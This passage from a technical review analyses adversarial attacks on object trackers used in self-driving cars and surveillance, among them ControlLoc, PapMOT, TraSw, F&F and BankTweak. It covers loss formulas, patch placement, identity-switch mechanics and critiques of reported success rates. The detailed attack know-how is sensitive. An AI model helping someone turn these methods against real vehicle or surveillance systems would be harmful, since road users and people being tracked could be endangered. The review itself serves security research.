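Smaller values of R and H shorten both effects. With R at 5 and H at 2, at 30 frames per second, the ghost lasts a sixth of a second and the car's absence a fifteenth of a second. Jia and colleagues found that hijacking took two to three frames on average whatever the settings, but a successful hijack would do much less harm under these conservative settings, which also make hiding attacks easier.

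The two waiting periods are common. Ma and colleagues surveyed the 15 highest-ranked trackers with public code on the MOT17 benchmark and found that 87% used both.

### How few frames are needed

Jia and colleagues picked 20 clips that suited the two scenarios from a random sample of 100 driving clips, so their results apply to situations that favour the attack. They used YOLOv3 as the detector and matched boxes to tracks by IoU alone. Hijacking took two to three consecutive frames on average, and with three frames it succeeded in nearly every clip.

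For comparison, they reproduced a 2018 patch attack by Zhong and colleagues that only hides the car. It succeeded reliably only when it fooled the detector for at least R frames; with fewer, its success rate was at most about 25%. Those successes occurred when the car changed heading while hidden and so reappeared away from where its track predicted, a mismatch that a hijack creates deliberately.

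Jia and colleagues also varied the filter's noise setting from 0.001 to 10, which covers the usual range of 0.01 to 10. They report that hijacking was slightly harder at high settings, where a false box moves the track less, but that three frames were still enough on average across the usual range.

The results for a single attacked frame fit this pattern less well. The success rate was 50% at a setting of 0.1 but only 30% at 0.01, although the lower setting should make the track follow the false box more closely. With 20 clips, those rates are ten successes and six, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

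Move-in attacks generally needed fewer frames than move-out attacks. Jia and colleagues attribute this to the motion of parked cars relative to the approaching vehicle. A parked car's track already has a velocity away from that vehicle's path, so pulling it towards the middle of the road changes the velocity more. ControlLoc's larger test did not reproduce the difference, with successful move-in attacks taking 2.8 frames on average and successful move-out attacks 2.7.

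### Did patches produce the false boxes?

Ma and colleagues argue that Jia and colleagues placed the false boxes by hand instead of using patches to make a detector produce them. If so, the experiment shows how easily a tracker loses an object after receiving false boxes, but not how easily an attacker can create those boxes.

The 2020 conference paper does not make clear whether the whole attack was tested. Some details suggest that it was. The paper gives a complete algorithm for generating the patches, in which the tracker receives whatever the detector outputs for the altered frame, and Jia and colleagues marked an area for the patch on the back of each target car. However, the paper mainly measures how many frames the patch needs to succeed in, and doesn't report how often a patch did succeed. The result of nearly 100% therefore holds only if the detector draws the right box in three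 consecutive frames.

The objection also comes partly from the original team, because Qi Alfred Chen co-wrote both papers. Ma, Wang and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, had made the point more mildly in 2023. They wrote in *WIP* (short for "work in progress") only that the original study had not evaluated how well its patch generation worked.

For ControlLoc, Ma and colleagues reproduced the original patch method and tested it on driving clips against four detectors. The patch succeeded in 20.69% of cases overall, with an average of 24.8% on three of the detectors and 8.3% on the fourth, YOLOX.

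The original formula helps to explain the low rate. A detector such as YOLOv3 first generates a large number of candidate boxes, each with a confidence score. It then discards those with low scores and removes near-duplicates, a step called non-maximum suppression. Jia and colleagues generate a patch by minimising a single sum:

L = L₁ + λL₂

L₁ is meant to erase the real box and L₂ to create the false one, while λ sets the balance between them. As printed, both terms apply to the same candidates, namely all those that contain the centre of the intended false box. For a candidate with confidence C, L₁ includes C², which is lowest when C is 0, and L₂ includes (1 − C)², which is lowest when C is 1. Ignoring the other terms, the sum is lowest at

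C = λ / (1 + λ)

Ma and colleagues tried λ values of 0.1, 1 and 10, for which this gives confidences of 0.09, 0.50 and 0.91. A low λ therefore suppresses all of these candidates, and a high λ favours all of them, including any that fit the real car. Their results roughly match this. At low values the car's box disappeared, while at high values it hardly changed or the detector drew several boxes.

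The 21% figure may somewhat understate the original method's success rate. It seems to be an average over all three values of λ, although Ma and colleagues found that 10 worked best. They also ran this comparison only on the tracker from Baidu Apollo, an open-source self-driving system, which had the lowest hijacking rate of the four trackers they tested. Even so, the gap between 21% and nearly 100% is too large for the original results to show that an attacker could hijack a tracker with a patch.

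### How ControlLoc creates the box

Ma and colleagues first addressed the problem in the 2023 work in progress. They alternated between the two aims instead of adding them together. As long as non-maximum suppression removed the chosen candidate box, the optimiser worked only on confidence scores. Once the box was kept, the optimiser switched to the box's position and shape.

In a small test, Ma and colleagues applied this method to ten clips of the move-out scenario, attacking two frames in each with a different patch image. The hijack succeeded in nine clips with YOLOv3 and in eight with Apollo's own detector. They suggest YOLOv3 was easier to attack because it divides the image into three grids of different sizes, which offers more candidates, while Apollo's detector uses only one grid.

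ControlLoc builds on this method, starting with a simpler way to choose where the false box goes. Jia and colleagues run the tracker to find the best position. *BankTweak* (2024), which attacks the appearance features that some trackers store, criticises hijacking for relying on model-specific details such as Kalman filter information. In ControlLoc, the attacker only needs to know the minimum IoU for a match. The algorithm slides a copy of the car's real box in the chosen direction until the overlap falls below that minimum, then moves it back one step. The attacker still needs full knowledge of the detector.

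The next task is to decide where on the car to put the patch. The algorithm lets a trial perturbation cover the back of the car and calculates a mask, M, which sets the strength of the perturbation at each pixel:

altered image = original × (1 − M) + perturbation × M

The optimiser pushes the values of the mask M towards 0 or 1 and encourages the high values to cluster together, because a patch has to be one solid block. A window the size of the patch then slides over the mask, and the patch goes where the average value is highest. The search takes only 20 iterations. In an earlier preprint on ControlLoc, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) observed that the search tended to put the patch on the side of the car opposite the direction of the pull.

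ControlLoc then selects the candidate boxes to change. Detectors of this kind divide the image into a grid, and each cell proposes boxes for objects centred near it. In many, each cell starts from several preset shapes called anchors. The algorithm finds the cell that contains the centre of the target box and picks the anchor that overlaps that box most. It also identifies the candidates for the car's real box, which it has to erase. YOLOX has no anchors and proposes only one box per cell, so the algorithm chooses a cell slightly further in the direction of the pull.

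With the two groups separated, ControlLoc can use much the same squared terms as the original method without applying both to the same box:

score loss = average of C² for the real car's boxes + μ × average of (1 − C)² for the false box's candidates

Here μ is a fixed weight, and the first average includes only boxes whose confidence is high enough to count as detections. The position loss falls as the false box overlaps the target box more and as their centres get closer:

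position loss = −log(IoU with the target box) + β × (distance between centres)²

where β is another fixed weight. At each step, the optimiser uses the position loss if the false box survives non-maximum suppression and the real box does not. Otherwise it uses the score loss. This means that it stops lowering the score loss as soon as the detector outputs the right box, and can spend the remaining changes to the patch on moving that box into place.

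Ma and colleagues compared alternating between the two losses with minimising a weighted sum of them. The false box starts with a very low score, so the score loss initially gives the optimiser little guidance on how to change the pixels. With weights of 1, 10 and 100 on the score loss, the score barely improved. A weight of 1,000 raised the score but left the box badly positioned. Alternating reduced both losses.

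That comparison uses loss values, however, so it does not show how many more hijacks the alternation produces. The evidence for patch location is more direct because it uses success rates. ControlLoc succeeded in 20% of cases in each scenario with patches at random positions on the back of the car, and in 90% of move-in and 80% of move-out cases with patches at the positions chosen by the search. With random placement it did no better than the original attack, and Ma and colleagues list random placement among that attack's weaknesses. Better placement may therefore account for much of the improvement.

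### ControlLoc's digital results

Ma and colleagues' main digital test used 20 clips from each of two driving datasets, Berkeley Deep Drive and KITTI, split equally between the move-in and move-out scenarios. It combined four detectors (YOLOv3, YOLOv5, YOLOX and Apollo's own) with four trackers (ByteTrack, BoT-SORT, StrongSORT and Apollo's own). The patches covered 12% of the target car's pixels on average. As in Jia and colleagues' study, an attack succeeded if the car's box matched no existing track when the attack ended.

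The average success rate was 98.1%, and successful attacks took an average of 2.8 frames. The frame average excludes failed attacks, but the published rates imply that only 12 of the 640 trials failed (16 combinations of detector and tracker, each tested on 40 clips).

Eight of the 12 failed attacks involved YOLOX, seven of them in the move-out scenario. Ma and colleagues suggest that YOLOX's anchor-free design makes it harder to hijack. They also rank Apollo's tracker as the most robust of the four, but this is based on five failed attacks in 160 trials, against one for ByteTrack. A better reason for the ranking is that successful attacks on Apollo's tracker took 3.2 frames on average, compared with 2.5 for StrongSORT.

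The 640 trials are not independent, because they reuse the same 40 clips. Ma and colleagues generated the patches using only the detectors, then tested them on all four trackers. The high success rate across trackers is more impressive because the attack did not have to be adapted to each one. StrongSORT compares appearance as well as position, yet the attack succeeded against it in 97.5% of trials. Jia and colleagues had predicted that hijacking would extend to appearance-based matching but had not tested it.

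Ma and colleagues compared the two methods directly on the Berkeley clips with Apollo's tracker. ControlLoc succeeded in 99.4% of cases on the three anchor-based detectors and 90% on YOLOX, compared with 24.8% and 8.3% for the original method. ControlLoc also worked about equally well at noise settings of 0.1, 1 and 10, and in some cases its results came close to those of an attacker who could place boxes at will.

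A hijack of this kind needs one pattern to move the box and others to hide the car in the following frames. An attacker who edits recorded video can change the patch from frame to frame, but a printed sheet always shows the same pattern, so Ma and colleagues used a monitor on the back of a car when they tested the attack on real roads.

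## How a patch creates phantom identities

A printed pattern cannot change between frames, but it can make the detector draw an extra box in every frame. If that box matches no existing track, the tracker gives it a new number and the wearer keeps theirs. If it fits the wearer's track better than the wearer's real box does, the tracker gives it the wearer's number instead, as in the earlier example. At the 2024 European Conference on Computer Vision, Long and colleagues presented PapMOT, a patch designed to cause this second outcome. In their digital tests, it caused far more identity switches than patches aimed only at the detector.

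### A phantom with its own number

A false box becomes a phantom identity, which Stadler (2023) calls a "ghost track" in *An Improved Association Pipeline for Multi Person Tracking*, only if it scores high enough to start a track. The threshold for starting a track can be higher than the one for continuing it. Roboflow's version of ByteTrack sets it 0.1 above the score that separates high-confidence boxes from low-confidence ones, and *No Train Yet* (Stanczyk, 2025) gives the same margin for a baseline tracker. If boxes are separated at 0.6, a new track needs a score of 0.7, so a false box scoring 0.65 could take over an existing track but not start a new one.

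The false box must also recur for H frames, which is easy to achieve with a patch that is always in view. Roboflow's version requires only one frame by default.

The wearer usually keeps their number because a box drawn around the patch alone is too small to match the wearer's predicted box well. If the patch covers a third of the predicted box, the false box's IoU with it is at most 0.33. The real box of someone walking steadily will have an IoU close to 1, so it keeps the number and the false box gets a new one.

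Such a phantom can still affect real people's identities. In one of Long and colleagues' printed-patch demonstrations, the tracker took a fixed patch for a pedestrian. When a person numbered 2 walked behind it, the tracker changed their number to 1, apparently the patch's number. A digital attack called F&F causes a similar error deliberately. It erases a person's box and surrounds the spot with false ones, which start new tracks. Wang and colleagues explain that when the real box returns, the tracker assigns it to one of those tracks. *BankTweak* points out that so many false boxes make the attack easier to notice.

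Attackers who want as many phantoms as possible have to keep the false boxes apart. In *TrackFlood*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) add digital noise optimized to increase both the number of false boxes and the distance between them. In their illustration, four boxes at horizontal positions 48, 50, 51 and 52 collapse into one track, while boxes at 10, 40, 60 and 90 become four. The extra tracks are meant to slow the tracker down, since each one adds to the work of matching. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) describes a digital attack that raised the average number of tracks in ByteTrack from about 20 to nearly 1,700. The tracking step went from 3 to 140 milliseconds, and MOTA fell from 57 to 1.

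A printed patch covers too little of the image to create enough phantoms to slow a tracker. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *SlowPerception* that it would have to be extremely large or very close to the camera. They instead projected patterns onto surfaces around the vehicle, which delayed its perception system by an average of 2.5 seconds. A person wearing a patch can probably add a few phantoms at most, so taking over an existing identity may do more damage.

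### Taking the wearer's number

The false box can take the wearer's number only if it resembles the wearer's box in size and position. Suppose the tracker predicts a box 100 pixels wide and 200 high for track 1. The wearer slows down suddenly, so the detector draws their real box 30 pixels to the left of the prediction. The patch produces a false box of the same size, 10 pixels to the left of the prediction.

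IoU of the real box = (100 − 30) / (100 + 30) = 0.54

IoU of the false box = (100 − 10) / (100 + 10) = 0.82

The tracker gives number 1 to the false box and starts a new track, number 3, for the real box. A false box of half the height, even perfectly positioned, would have had an IoU of 0.50, so the tracker would have given number 1 to the real box.

One such frame can be enough to keep track 1 on the false box for as long as the patch keeps producing it. With the same filter as in the hijacking example, track 1 would next predict a box about 7 pixels to the left of the original prediction. If neither detected box moves, the false box has an IoU of 0.94 with that new prediction, compared with 0.62 for the real box. Track 3 meanwhile follows the real box.

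The false box takes the wearer's identity number only because the real box is 30 pixels from its predicted position. If the wearer had moved as predicted, the real box would have matched almost perfectly and kept the number. The switch therefore requires a wrong prediction, perhaps because the wearer changes speed, the camera jolts or the frame rate is low. The patch may also distort the wearer's own box, which became much less accurate in a printed-patch demonstration by Long and colleagues.

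The false box can also be too close to the real one. In the example, they are 20 pixels apart, with an IoU of 0.67. Non-maximum suppression deletes the lower-scoring of two boxes whose IoU exceeds a threshold, so it keeps both at a threshold of 0.7 but only one at 0.5. If it keeps only the false box, the attack achieves little because number 1 stays on a box that still covers most of the wearer.

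### What lowering the wearer's score adds

If the patch also pushes the real box's score below ByteTrack's split at 0.6, the false box enters the matching first and no longer has to be the better fit. Assuming that the false box scores above 0.6 and that a new track requires 0.7, the wearer's own score determines what happens:

| Score of the wearer's real box | What happens to the real box |
|---|---|
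| Above 0.7 | It competes for number 1 and starts a new track if it loses |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | It competes for number 1 and gets no number if it loses |
| Below 0.6 | It can have number 1 only if the false box has not already taken it |

When the real box scores below 0.6, the false box needs only the minimum IoU of 0.2 to take the wearer's number. In the example, it could match from up to 66 pixels away from the prediction, but would have to be within 30 pixels to beat the real box. The wearer then has no number until their score recovers, unless the real box matches a leftover track nearby.

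This explanation is an inference from Zhang and colleagues' description of ByteTrack. Long and colleagues say only that the original box's confidence has to fall for the patch's box to replace it. They do not discuss the two rounds of matching.

### PapMOT's three losses

Long and colleagues start with a random pattern, paste it onto people in video frames and adjust its pixels to minimise a weighted sum of three losses. During training they rotate, rescale, blur and brighten or darken the patch, so that it works on average over many views. This is called expectation over transformation, or EOT. The sum is

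L = L_bbr + 2.5 × L_tv + 2 × L_ap

The score loss, L_ap, is the average detection score of the N people wearing the patch:

L_ap = (1/N) × Σ sᵢ

The smoothness loss, L_tv, adds up the colour differences between neighbouring pixels, which discourages fine speckle that a printer or camera would lose. With I(i, j) as the value of the pixel in row i and column j,

L_tv = Σ √[(I(i, j) − I(i+1, j))² + (I(i, j) − I(i, j+1))²]

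The new part is the box loss, L_bbr:

L_bbr = (1/N) × Σ (wᵢ / frame width + hᵢ / frame height) + 1 − (1/N) × Σ IoU(Pᵢ, Tᵢ)

Pᵢ is the box that the detector draws for the patch, Tᵢ is the box for the person wearing it, and wᵢ and hᵢ are the width and height of the person's box. The IoU part makes the two boxes similar in size and position, which the theft requires. The size part rewards shrinking the person's box, and Long and colleagues acknowledge that this seems to push the box towards zero size. They report that in practice the boxes do not vanish and more new boxes appear, which they attribute to the balance between the size part and the IoU part.

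For example, in a frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, a box of 100 by 200 contributes 0.24 to the size part. Suppose it has an IoU of 0.67 with the patch's box. Shrinking it to nothing would remove the 0.24 but also lose the 0.67 of overlap, so the result would be worse overall. For someone close to the camera, a box of 400 by 800 pixels contributes 0.95, so shrinking it to nothing would improve the result even if the same overlap were lost. Shrinking both boxes together would also reduce the size part, without any loss of overlap.

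The extra boxes probably appear because non-maximum suppression can fail to remove smaller boxes. *Daedalus* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2019) created false detections by raising the confidence of candidate boxes while shrinking them. Two boxes 100 pixels wide with centres 20 pixels apart have an IoU of 0.67. If both shrink to half their size without moving, the IoU falls to 0.43, and a detector with a threshold of 0.5 keeps both. At its most effective, the Daedalus attack made 99.9% of the detector's output false. Wu and colleagues' flooding attack also manipulates confidence and box size.

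Long and colleagues do not offer this explanation, and their published ablations remove the whole box loss, not just the size part, so they do not test it. If the explanation is right, PapMOT might work differently on newer detectors that learn to output one box per object instead of using non-maximum suppression. Gu and colleagues flooded three such detectors with phantoms, but their attack spreads the phantoms out, so it does not show whether a patch could make these detectors draw two overlapping boxes for one person.

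### Training without a tracker

None of the three losses involves the tracker. The box loss compares the false box with the person's box in the same frame, but does not check which one better fits the track's prediction. Unlike a hijacking attack, PapMOT therefore does not plan when the false box will take over the person's track. It keeps a false box next to the wearer and relies on the tracker to match the track to it at some point, so the attacker does not need to know H, R or the Kalman filter's settings.

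Long and colleagues also crop individual people from the videos at different times and train the patch on these crops along with the full frames, aiming to make the tracking results less consistent from frame to frame. The losses still treat each image separately, so training on the crops does not directly optimize the patch to cause changes over time. The crops more likely help by showing the same person at many sizes and in many poses, which would make the false box recur more reliably as that person walks. The main experiments do not include a patch trained without the crops, so their contribution is unknown.

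### Digital results

Long and colleagues tested PapMOT on ByteTrack and FairMOT with half of all boxes under attack. They used three pedestrian benchmarks (MOT15, MOT17 and MOT20) and BDD100K, a set of driving videos that also includes vehicles. Of their scores, IOR best indicates lost identities. For comparison, the table includes a patch that Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé published in 2019 to fool person detectors, and TraSw, a digital noise attack by Lin and colleagues.

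| Benchmark and tracker | PapMOT TASR | PapMOT STASR | PapMOT IOR | Detector-only patch IOR | TraSw IOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOT15, FairMOT | 76.4 | 85.0 | 62.3 | 6.3 | 66.2 |
| MOT15, ByteTrack | 85.3 | 79.2 | 65.9 | 8.2 | 55.4 |
| MOT17, FairMOT | 76.8 | 93.0 | 46.2 | 6.2 | 44.8 |
| MOT17, ByteTrack | 94.6 | 89.6 | 79.5 | 7.4 | 42.3 |
| MOT20, FairMOT | 61.9 | 49.5 | 56.6 | 4.4 | 67.0 |
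| MOT20, ByteTrack | 58.5 | 41.6 | 53.9 | 6.8 | 64.2 |
| BDD100K, FairMOT | 46.4 | 54.7 | 34.1 | 5.2 | 23.3 |
| BDD100K, ByteTrack | 63.4 | 61.2 | 38.8 | 7.6 | 19.3 |

The detector-only patch does a lot of damage but changes few identities. Against ByteTrack on MOT17, its STASR of 76.7 is not far below PapMOT's, but its IOR is less than a tenth of PapMOT's. AdvTexture, a clothing texture that also attacks only the detector, has IOR scores between 2.9 and 6.0 across the eight tests.

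IOR also counts switches that a tracker would make without any attack, but these explain little of PapMOT's score, since random noise had an IOR of only 0.4 on either tracker on MOT20. IOR may also miss some identity thefts if the false box closely fits the person wearing the patch.

Long and colleagues count only overlapping objects as attacked, so their results apply mainly to people in crowded parts of a scene and less to someone walking alone. In a crowd, a false box may also match a neighbour's track.

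### Which loss does the work

The comparison with the 2019 patch has a weakness, since that patch was originally designed for an older detector. Long and colleagues do not say in the main paper whether they optimised it again for the detectors they attacked. A fairer comparison comes from their ablation, in which they removed one loss at a time from PapMOT itself and tested the result on MOT17:

| Patch | ByteTrack TASR | ByteTrack STASR | ByteTrack IOR | FairMOT TASR | FairMOT STASR | FairMOT IOR |
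|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three losses | 94.6 | 89.6 | 79.5 | 76.8 | 93.0 | 46.2 |
| Without the box loss | 61.3 | 64.7 | 7.2 | 50.5 | 43.3 | 5.6 |
| Without the score loss | 21.9 | 26.8 | 52.6 | 11.0 | 13.1 | 29.3 |

Without the box loss, PapMOT scores almost the same IOR as the 2019 patch. This is the best evidence that changing identities requires a false box that resembles the wearer's, and fooling the detector more often is not enough. The score loss accounts for most of the fall in tracking scores but alone causes few switches. The two losses reinforce each other. Against ByteTrack, the patches with only one of them have IORs of 7.2 and 52.6, which add up to 59.8, compared with 79.5 for the full patch.

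The ablation only weakly supports the idea that a low score helps the attack because ByteTrack matches boxes in two rounds. If that were the main reason, removing the score loss should weaken the attack more on ByteTrack than on FairMOT. But IOR falls by about a third on both, from 79.5 to 52.6 on ByteTrack and from 46.2 to 29.3 on FairMOT. A simpler effect may matter as much. If the wearer's score falls far enough, the detector stops reporting the real box, which leaves any tracker with only the false one.

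FairMOT relies mainly on appearance, but it may still confuse the false box with the real one. It takes each appearance vector from the centre of the box, and the centres of two boxes 20 pixels apart would both fall on the wearer, so the vectors may be too similar to tell apart. This too is an inference, and the ablation does not test it.

Long and colleagues also tested plain white, plain black and photographic patches the same size as their printed adversarial patches. The tracker kept the same identity number for each wearer, so covering part of the body was not enough to cause an identity switch.

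### Where the noise attack does better

TraSw has a higher IOR than PapMOT in three of the eight tests: FairMOT on MOT15 and both trackers on MOT20. Long and colleagues suggest that this is because TraSw attacks only the association step. TraSw also needs people to overlap, which they do constantly on MOT20. Its test videos average 170 pedestrians per image, according to Zhang and colleagues. PapMOT has a higher TASR in all eight tests, mainly because it also disrupts detection. An attacker who could edit the video and wanted only to confuse identities in a dense crowd would do better with TraSw.

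### Training and testing on MOT17

PapMOT scores highest on MOT17, a benchmark that Long and colleagues used to train the patch. They also trained it on crops of people from MOT17 and on another pedestrian dataset, ETHZ. They attribute its success on MOT17 largely to including this data. The detectors in both target trackers were also trained on MOT17 and ETHZ.

MOT17 has no separate validation set, so Zhang and colleagues trained their tracker on the first half of each training video and tested it on the second half. The main PapMOT paper does not describe any such split for the patch. If the same people appeared in both training and testing, the 79.5 measures how well the patch works on people it was optimised for, and it might work less well when worn by someone else. The detectors' own training on MOT17 could instead have lowered the score, since they may be harder to fool on images they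 were trained on.

MOT20 and BDD100K are better tests because the patch was not trained on either. Against ByteTrack, IOR falls to 53.9 on MOT20 and 38.8 on BDD100K, which is still several times higher than for the detector-only patches. Unfamiliar data cannot explain the whole drop, because PapMOT has a higher IOR against FairMOT on MOT20 than on MOT17.

On BDD100K, Zhang and colleagues turned off ByteTrack's Kalman filter because the camera moves a lot and the annotations have a low frame rate. They also matched boxes by appearance first. If Long and colleagues did the same, a false box in the right place would not have been enough to take an identity number, which could explain part of the lower score.

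### Later patches

None of the later work discussed here replicates PapMOT's results. In their 2026 review of physical attacks on surveillance, Dela Cruz and colleagues cite PapMOT as a sign that research is moving from missed detections to lost identities, but they report no independent test of it. Newer attacks on identity, such as those by Wang and colleagues and in *Out of Sight, Out of Track*, have mostly used other methods.

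In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), a pedestrian with a patch printed on A4 paper stood facing an approaching car. Once the car was within 4 metres, the YOLOv4-tiny detector missed the pedestrian for more than two consecutive seconds. At 30 frames per second, that would be just long enough for a tracker with R at 60 to delete the track. But the experiment did not include a tracker, so it does not show what would happen to the pedestrian's identity number.

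## How identities are switched or passed between objects

The patches described so far act on one object, either by pulling its track away or by giving its ID to a false box. Other attacks exploit a second object nearby. When two people cross, the tracker has two tracks and two boxes in almost the same place, and a small error can make it match each track to the wrong box. Most attacks that cause this alter the video, but one needs only a person who walks in a particular way.

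### Why people who cross are easy to confuse

Suppose two people are exactly where their tracks predict, and both have boxes 60 pixels wide. The correct pairing has a total IoU of 2. The swapped pairing has a total of 0 when the boxes are 60 pixels apart horizontally and only touch, 1.0 when they are 20 pixels apart, and 1.7 when they are 5 pixels apart. The tracker's margin for error, which is the difference between the correct and swapped totals, therefore shrinks from 2 to 0.3.

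Appearance is least reliable when two people cross paths, because a box around one person then contains part of the other. Wang and colleagues filmed pairs of people crossing paths at random, without an attack. Six trackers passed an identity number from one person to the other in 0% to 20% of crossings, depending on the tracker, the scene and the clothes. DeepSORT, which matches mainly by appearance and uses motion only to rule out unlikely pairs, did so in 22.5% to 40%.

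The error lasts because each track goes on learning from the wrong person. After a swap, the Kalman filter corrects track 1 with person 2's position, so its next prediction is for person 2. The appearance that FairMOT stores for each track drifts in the same way:

new record = α × old record + (1 − α) × latest appearance

If α is 0.9, for example, person 1 makes up less than half of track 1's record after seven wrong matches and about a tenth after 22. From then on, both position and appearance favour the wrong pairing, so the attacker doesn't need to do anything more to maintain it.

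### Noise that swaps two crossing people

Lin and colleagues designed TraSw to create such a swap with faint noise. It has two parts, which can work together or separately. The first changes how the two people appear to the tracker, by minimising a sum over both of them:

push-pull loss = Σ (similarity to own track − similarity to the other's track)

The noise pushes each person's appearance vector away from the record for their own track and towards the record for the other person's track. In FairMOT, the attack does this at nine positions around each person's centre, in case the detected centre shifts slightly.

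The second part moves the boxes. FairMOT's detector produces a map whose peaks mark the centres of people. The noise lowers the peak at a person's real centre and raises a point closer to where the other track's person is expected to be. During the optimisation, this point advances in steps of one grid cell, or four pixels. Lin and colleagues used only this part against ByteTrack, which they ran without appearance matching.

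TraSw starts only after the tracker has followed a person for more than 10 frames and that person's box overlaps someone else's with an IoU above 0.2. It then attacks up to 20 frames. The results below are percentages of the people who met both conditions, and the frame counts are averages for successful attacks.

| Benchmark and tracker | TraSw success | Frames attacked by TraSw | Hijacking success | Hiding success |
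|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOT15, FairMOT | 93.3% | 4.3 | 92.9% | 92.8% |
| MOT15, ByteTrack | 89.9% | 4.1 | 81.9% | 85.1% |
| MOT17, FairMOT | 91.0% | 4.7 | 79.2% | 82.8% |
| MOT17, ByteTrack | 91.1% | 4.2 | 67.5% | 70.4% |
| MOT20, FairMOT | 96.5% | 3.9 | 84.0% | 84.0% |
| MOT20, ByteTrack | 94.8% | 3.5 | 58.7% | 61.9% |

Lin and colleagues' headline success rate, above 95% with an average of four frames attacked, applies only to FairMOT on the crowded MOT20 benchmark, and only to people who meet the overlap condition. About 80% of people met it in most scenes and about 90% on MOT20, so the attack would work on roughly 73% of all the people FairMOT tracks on MOT17 and 87% on MOT20.

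These rates count an attack as successful if it separates the person from their original track, even if no identities are swapped. On MOT15 with FairMOT, hiding the person scores within half a point of TraSw, although hiding is not designed to swap identities. TraSw's advantage there is that it needs fewer frames and less noise.

Moving the boxes matters more than changing appearance. Against FairMOT on MOT17, the attack's success rate fell from 91.0% to 90.0% without the appearance part and to 81.2% without the box part. This result is surprising because FairMOT relies mainly on appearance. One likely reason is that moving the detected centre towards another person also changes the appearance vector that FairMOT extracts there. Lin and colleagues instead conclude that FairMOT's appearance vectors do not separate people well at close range. In their example, the similarities crossed over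 even in the unaltered video.

### Surrounding one person with false boxes

Trackers make more identity switches in crowds, so *F&F Attack* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2023) imitates a crowd around each target. Its digital noise erases the person's real box and adds four smaller ones, shifted diagonally towards the real box's corners. By default, each false box has 80% of the real box's width and height and an IoU of 0.43 with it. Each overlaps the real box enough to match the person's track, but the false boxes overlap one another too little for non-maximum suppression to delete them.

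The person's own movement helps cause the switch. Suppose person 1 walks right at 10 pixels a frame and the tracker matches each box to the nearest last position. The person is centred at pixel 0 before the attack, 10 during the one attacked frame and 20 afterwards. In the attacked frame, four false boxes replace the real one, two centred at −10 and two at 30. The tracker gives number 1 to a box at −10, because it is nearer to the person's last position, and starts new tracks for the others. When the real box returns at 20, it is 30 pixels from track 1 but only 10 from a new track, so the tracker gives the person that track's number.

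With four false boxes, one keeps the old identity number and three get new ones. If the returning person were equally likely to match any of them, the number would change 75% of the time. Zhou and colleagues measured 74% and 75% after attacking a single frame on CenterTrack, which estimates how far each object has moved between frames instead of using a Kalman filter. With three attacked frames, the rate was 78% to 88% on SORT and 85% to 89% on ByteTrack. Hiding people for the same number of frames changed at most 4% of numbers. Hiding was far more effective in Lin and colleagues' test, but there it could last up to 20 frames and every target overlapped another person.

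The new tracks must exist before the real box returns. In this test, ByteTrack and SORT were configured to keep a new track on probation for one frame, and attacks succeeded much more often once they lasted two frames. A tracker with a longer probation period (H = 6) would require a longer attack.

F&F switches a person's identity but is not designed to transfer it to someone else. The person gets a new identity number from a phantom, while the old number stays on a track with no person behind it. In a crowd, the tracker might match that track to a neighbour.

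Trackers that compare appearance are harder to attack, because their record of a person's appearance changes slowly and still resembles the person when the false boxes disappear. Wang and colleagues describe F&F as ineffective against advanced trackers of this kind. The published version of *BankTweak* supports a narrower conclusion, since F&F lowered StrongSORT's IDF1 by only 1.2 points on MOT17 but lowered DeepSORT's by 19.8 points on MOT20.

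### Corrupting the stored appearance

The BankTweak attack targets trackers that store each person's recent appearance vectors in a feature bank and compare every new box with the most similar entry. These trackers match by appearance first, then use IoU for whatever remains unmatched. The attack works without moving any boxes.

If two people are made to resemble each other for just one frame, their identity numbers revert when the noise stops, because each bank still contains the person's real appearance. BankTweak therefore adds misleading entries to the banks over three frames and uses two more to swap the identities. It uses two artificial appearances: X, which is unlike person 1, and Y, which is unlike person 2.

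| Attacked frame | Person 1 resembles | Person 2 resembles | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | Y | Position keeps both numbers correct, and X and Y enter the banks |
| 2 | Person 2 | Y | Numbers stay correct, and bank 1 gains an entry resembling person 2 |
| 3 | X | Person 1 | Numbers stay correct, and bank 2 gains an entry resembling person 1 |
| 4 | Y | Person 2, unaltered | Numbers swap |
| 5 | Person 1, unaltered | X | Numbers stay swapped |

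In the second frame, both people resemble something in bank 2, but the tracker gives number 2 to person 2, who is the closer match. Person 1 resembles nothing in bank 1, so the tracker matches them by position instead, gives them number 1 and stores the misleading appearance in bank 1.

By the fourth frame, the tracker's attempt to find the best overall pairing works against it. *BankTweak* gives typical cosine distances, where a lower number means a closer resemblance:

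| Cosine distance | Bank 1 | Bank 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1, made to resemble Y | 0.90 | 0.07 |
| Person 2, unaltered | 0.07 | 0.02 |

Person 2's best match is still their own bank, but the Hungarian algorithm swaps the identity numbers because the swapped pairing has a total distance of only 0.14, compared with 0.92 for the correct one. The same happens in the fifth frame with the two people's roles reversed. Each bank then contains a recent, unaltered view of the other person, which keeps the numbers swapped after the attack ends.

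BankTweak lowered IDF1 by 13.6 to 27.3 points across three trackers and two benchmarks but hardly changed the number of detected objects. Without the last two frames of the attack, IDF1 on DeepSORT fell by 2.3 points instead of 21.8. The attack was weaker with some detectors. In the 2024 preprint of *BankTweak*, when StrongSORT used DETR, a transformer-based detector, its IDF1 fell only from 53.3 to 52.5.

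The setup of the main comparison with other attacks favours BankTweak. Trackers normally reject a match if the box is too far from the track's predicted position. BankTweak chooses its pairs at random, so many would be too far apart to swap. The comparison sets this distance limit to its maximum, so distant pairs can swap. The same change weakens F&F and hijacking, because they depend on the real box returning outside the limit. The headline advantage of 11.8 times over F&F also comes from the most favourable case, StrongSORT on MOT17. For DeepSORT on MOT20, IDF1 fell by 27.3 points under BankTweak and 19.8 under F&F, a ratio of 1.4.

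BankTweak's attacker must know the detector and the appearance network, and must intercept the video between the camera and a server. By default, the attack runs up to 150 rounds of optimisation per frame, which is hard to fit into the 33 milliseconds between frames of a live stream. In one test, allowing four times as much change to each pixel cut this to 20 rounds. The attack also needs at least two people in view, as every frame of both benchmarks had.

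### Passing on a number by walking

In AdvTraj, Wang and colleagues' attack by movement alone, the attacker makes the tracker's predictions wrong near another person, the target. The tracker swaps their numbers when

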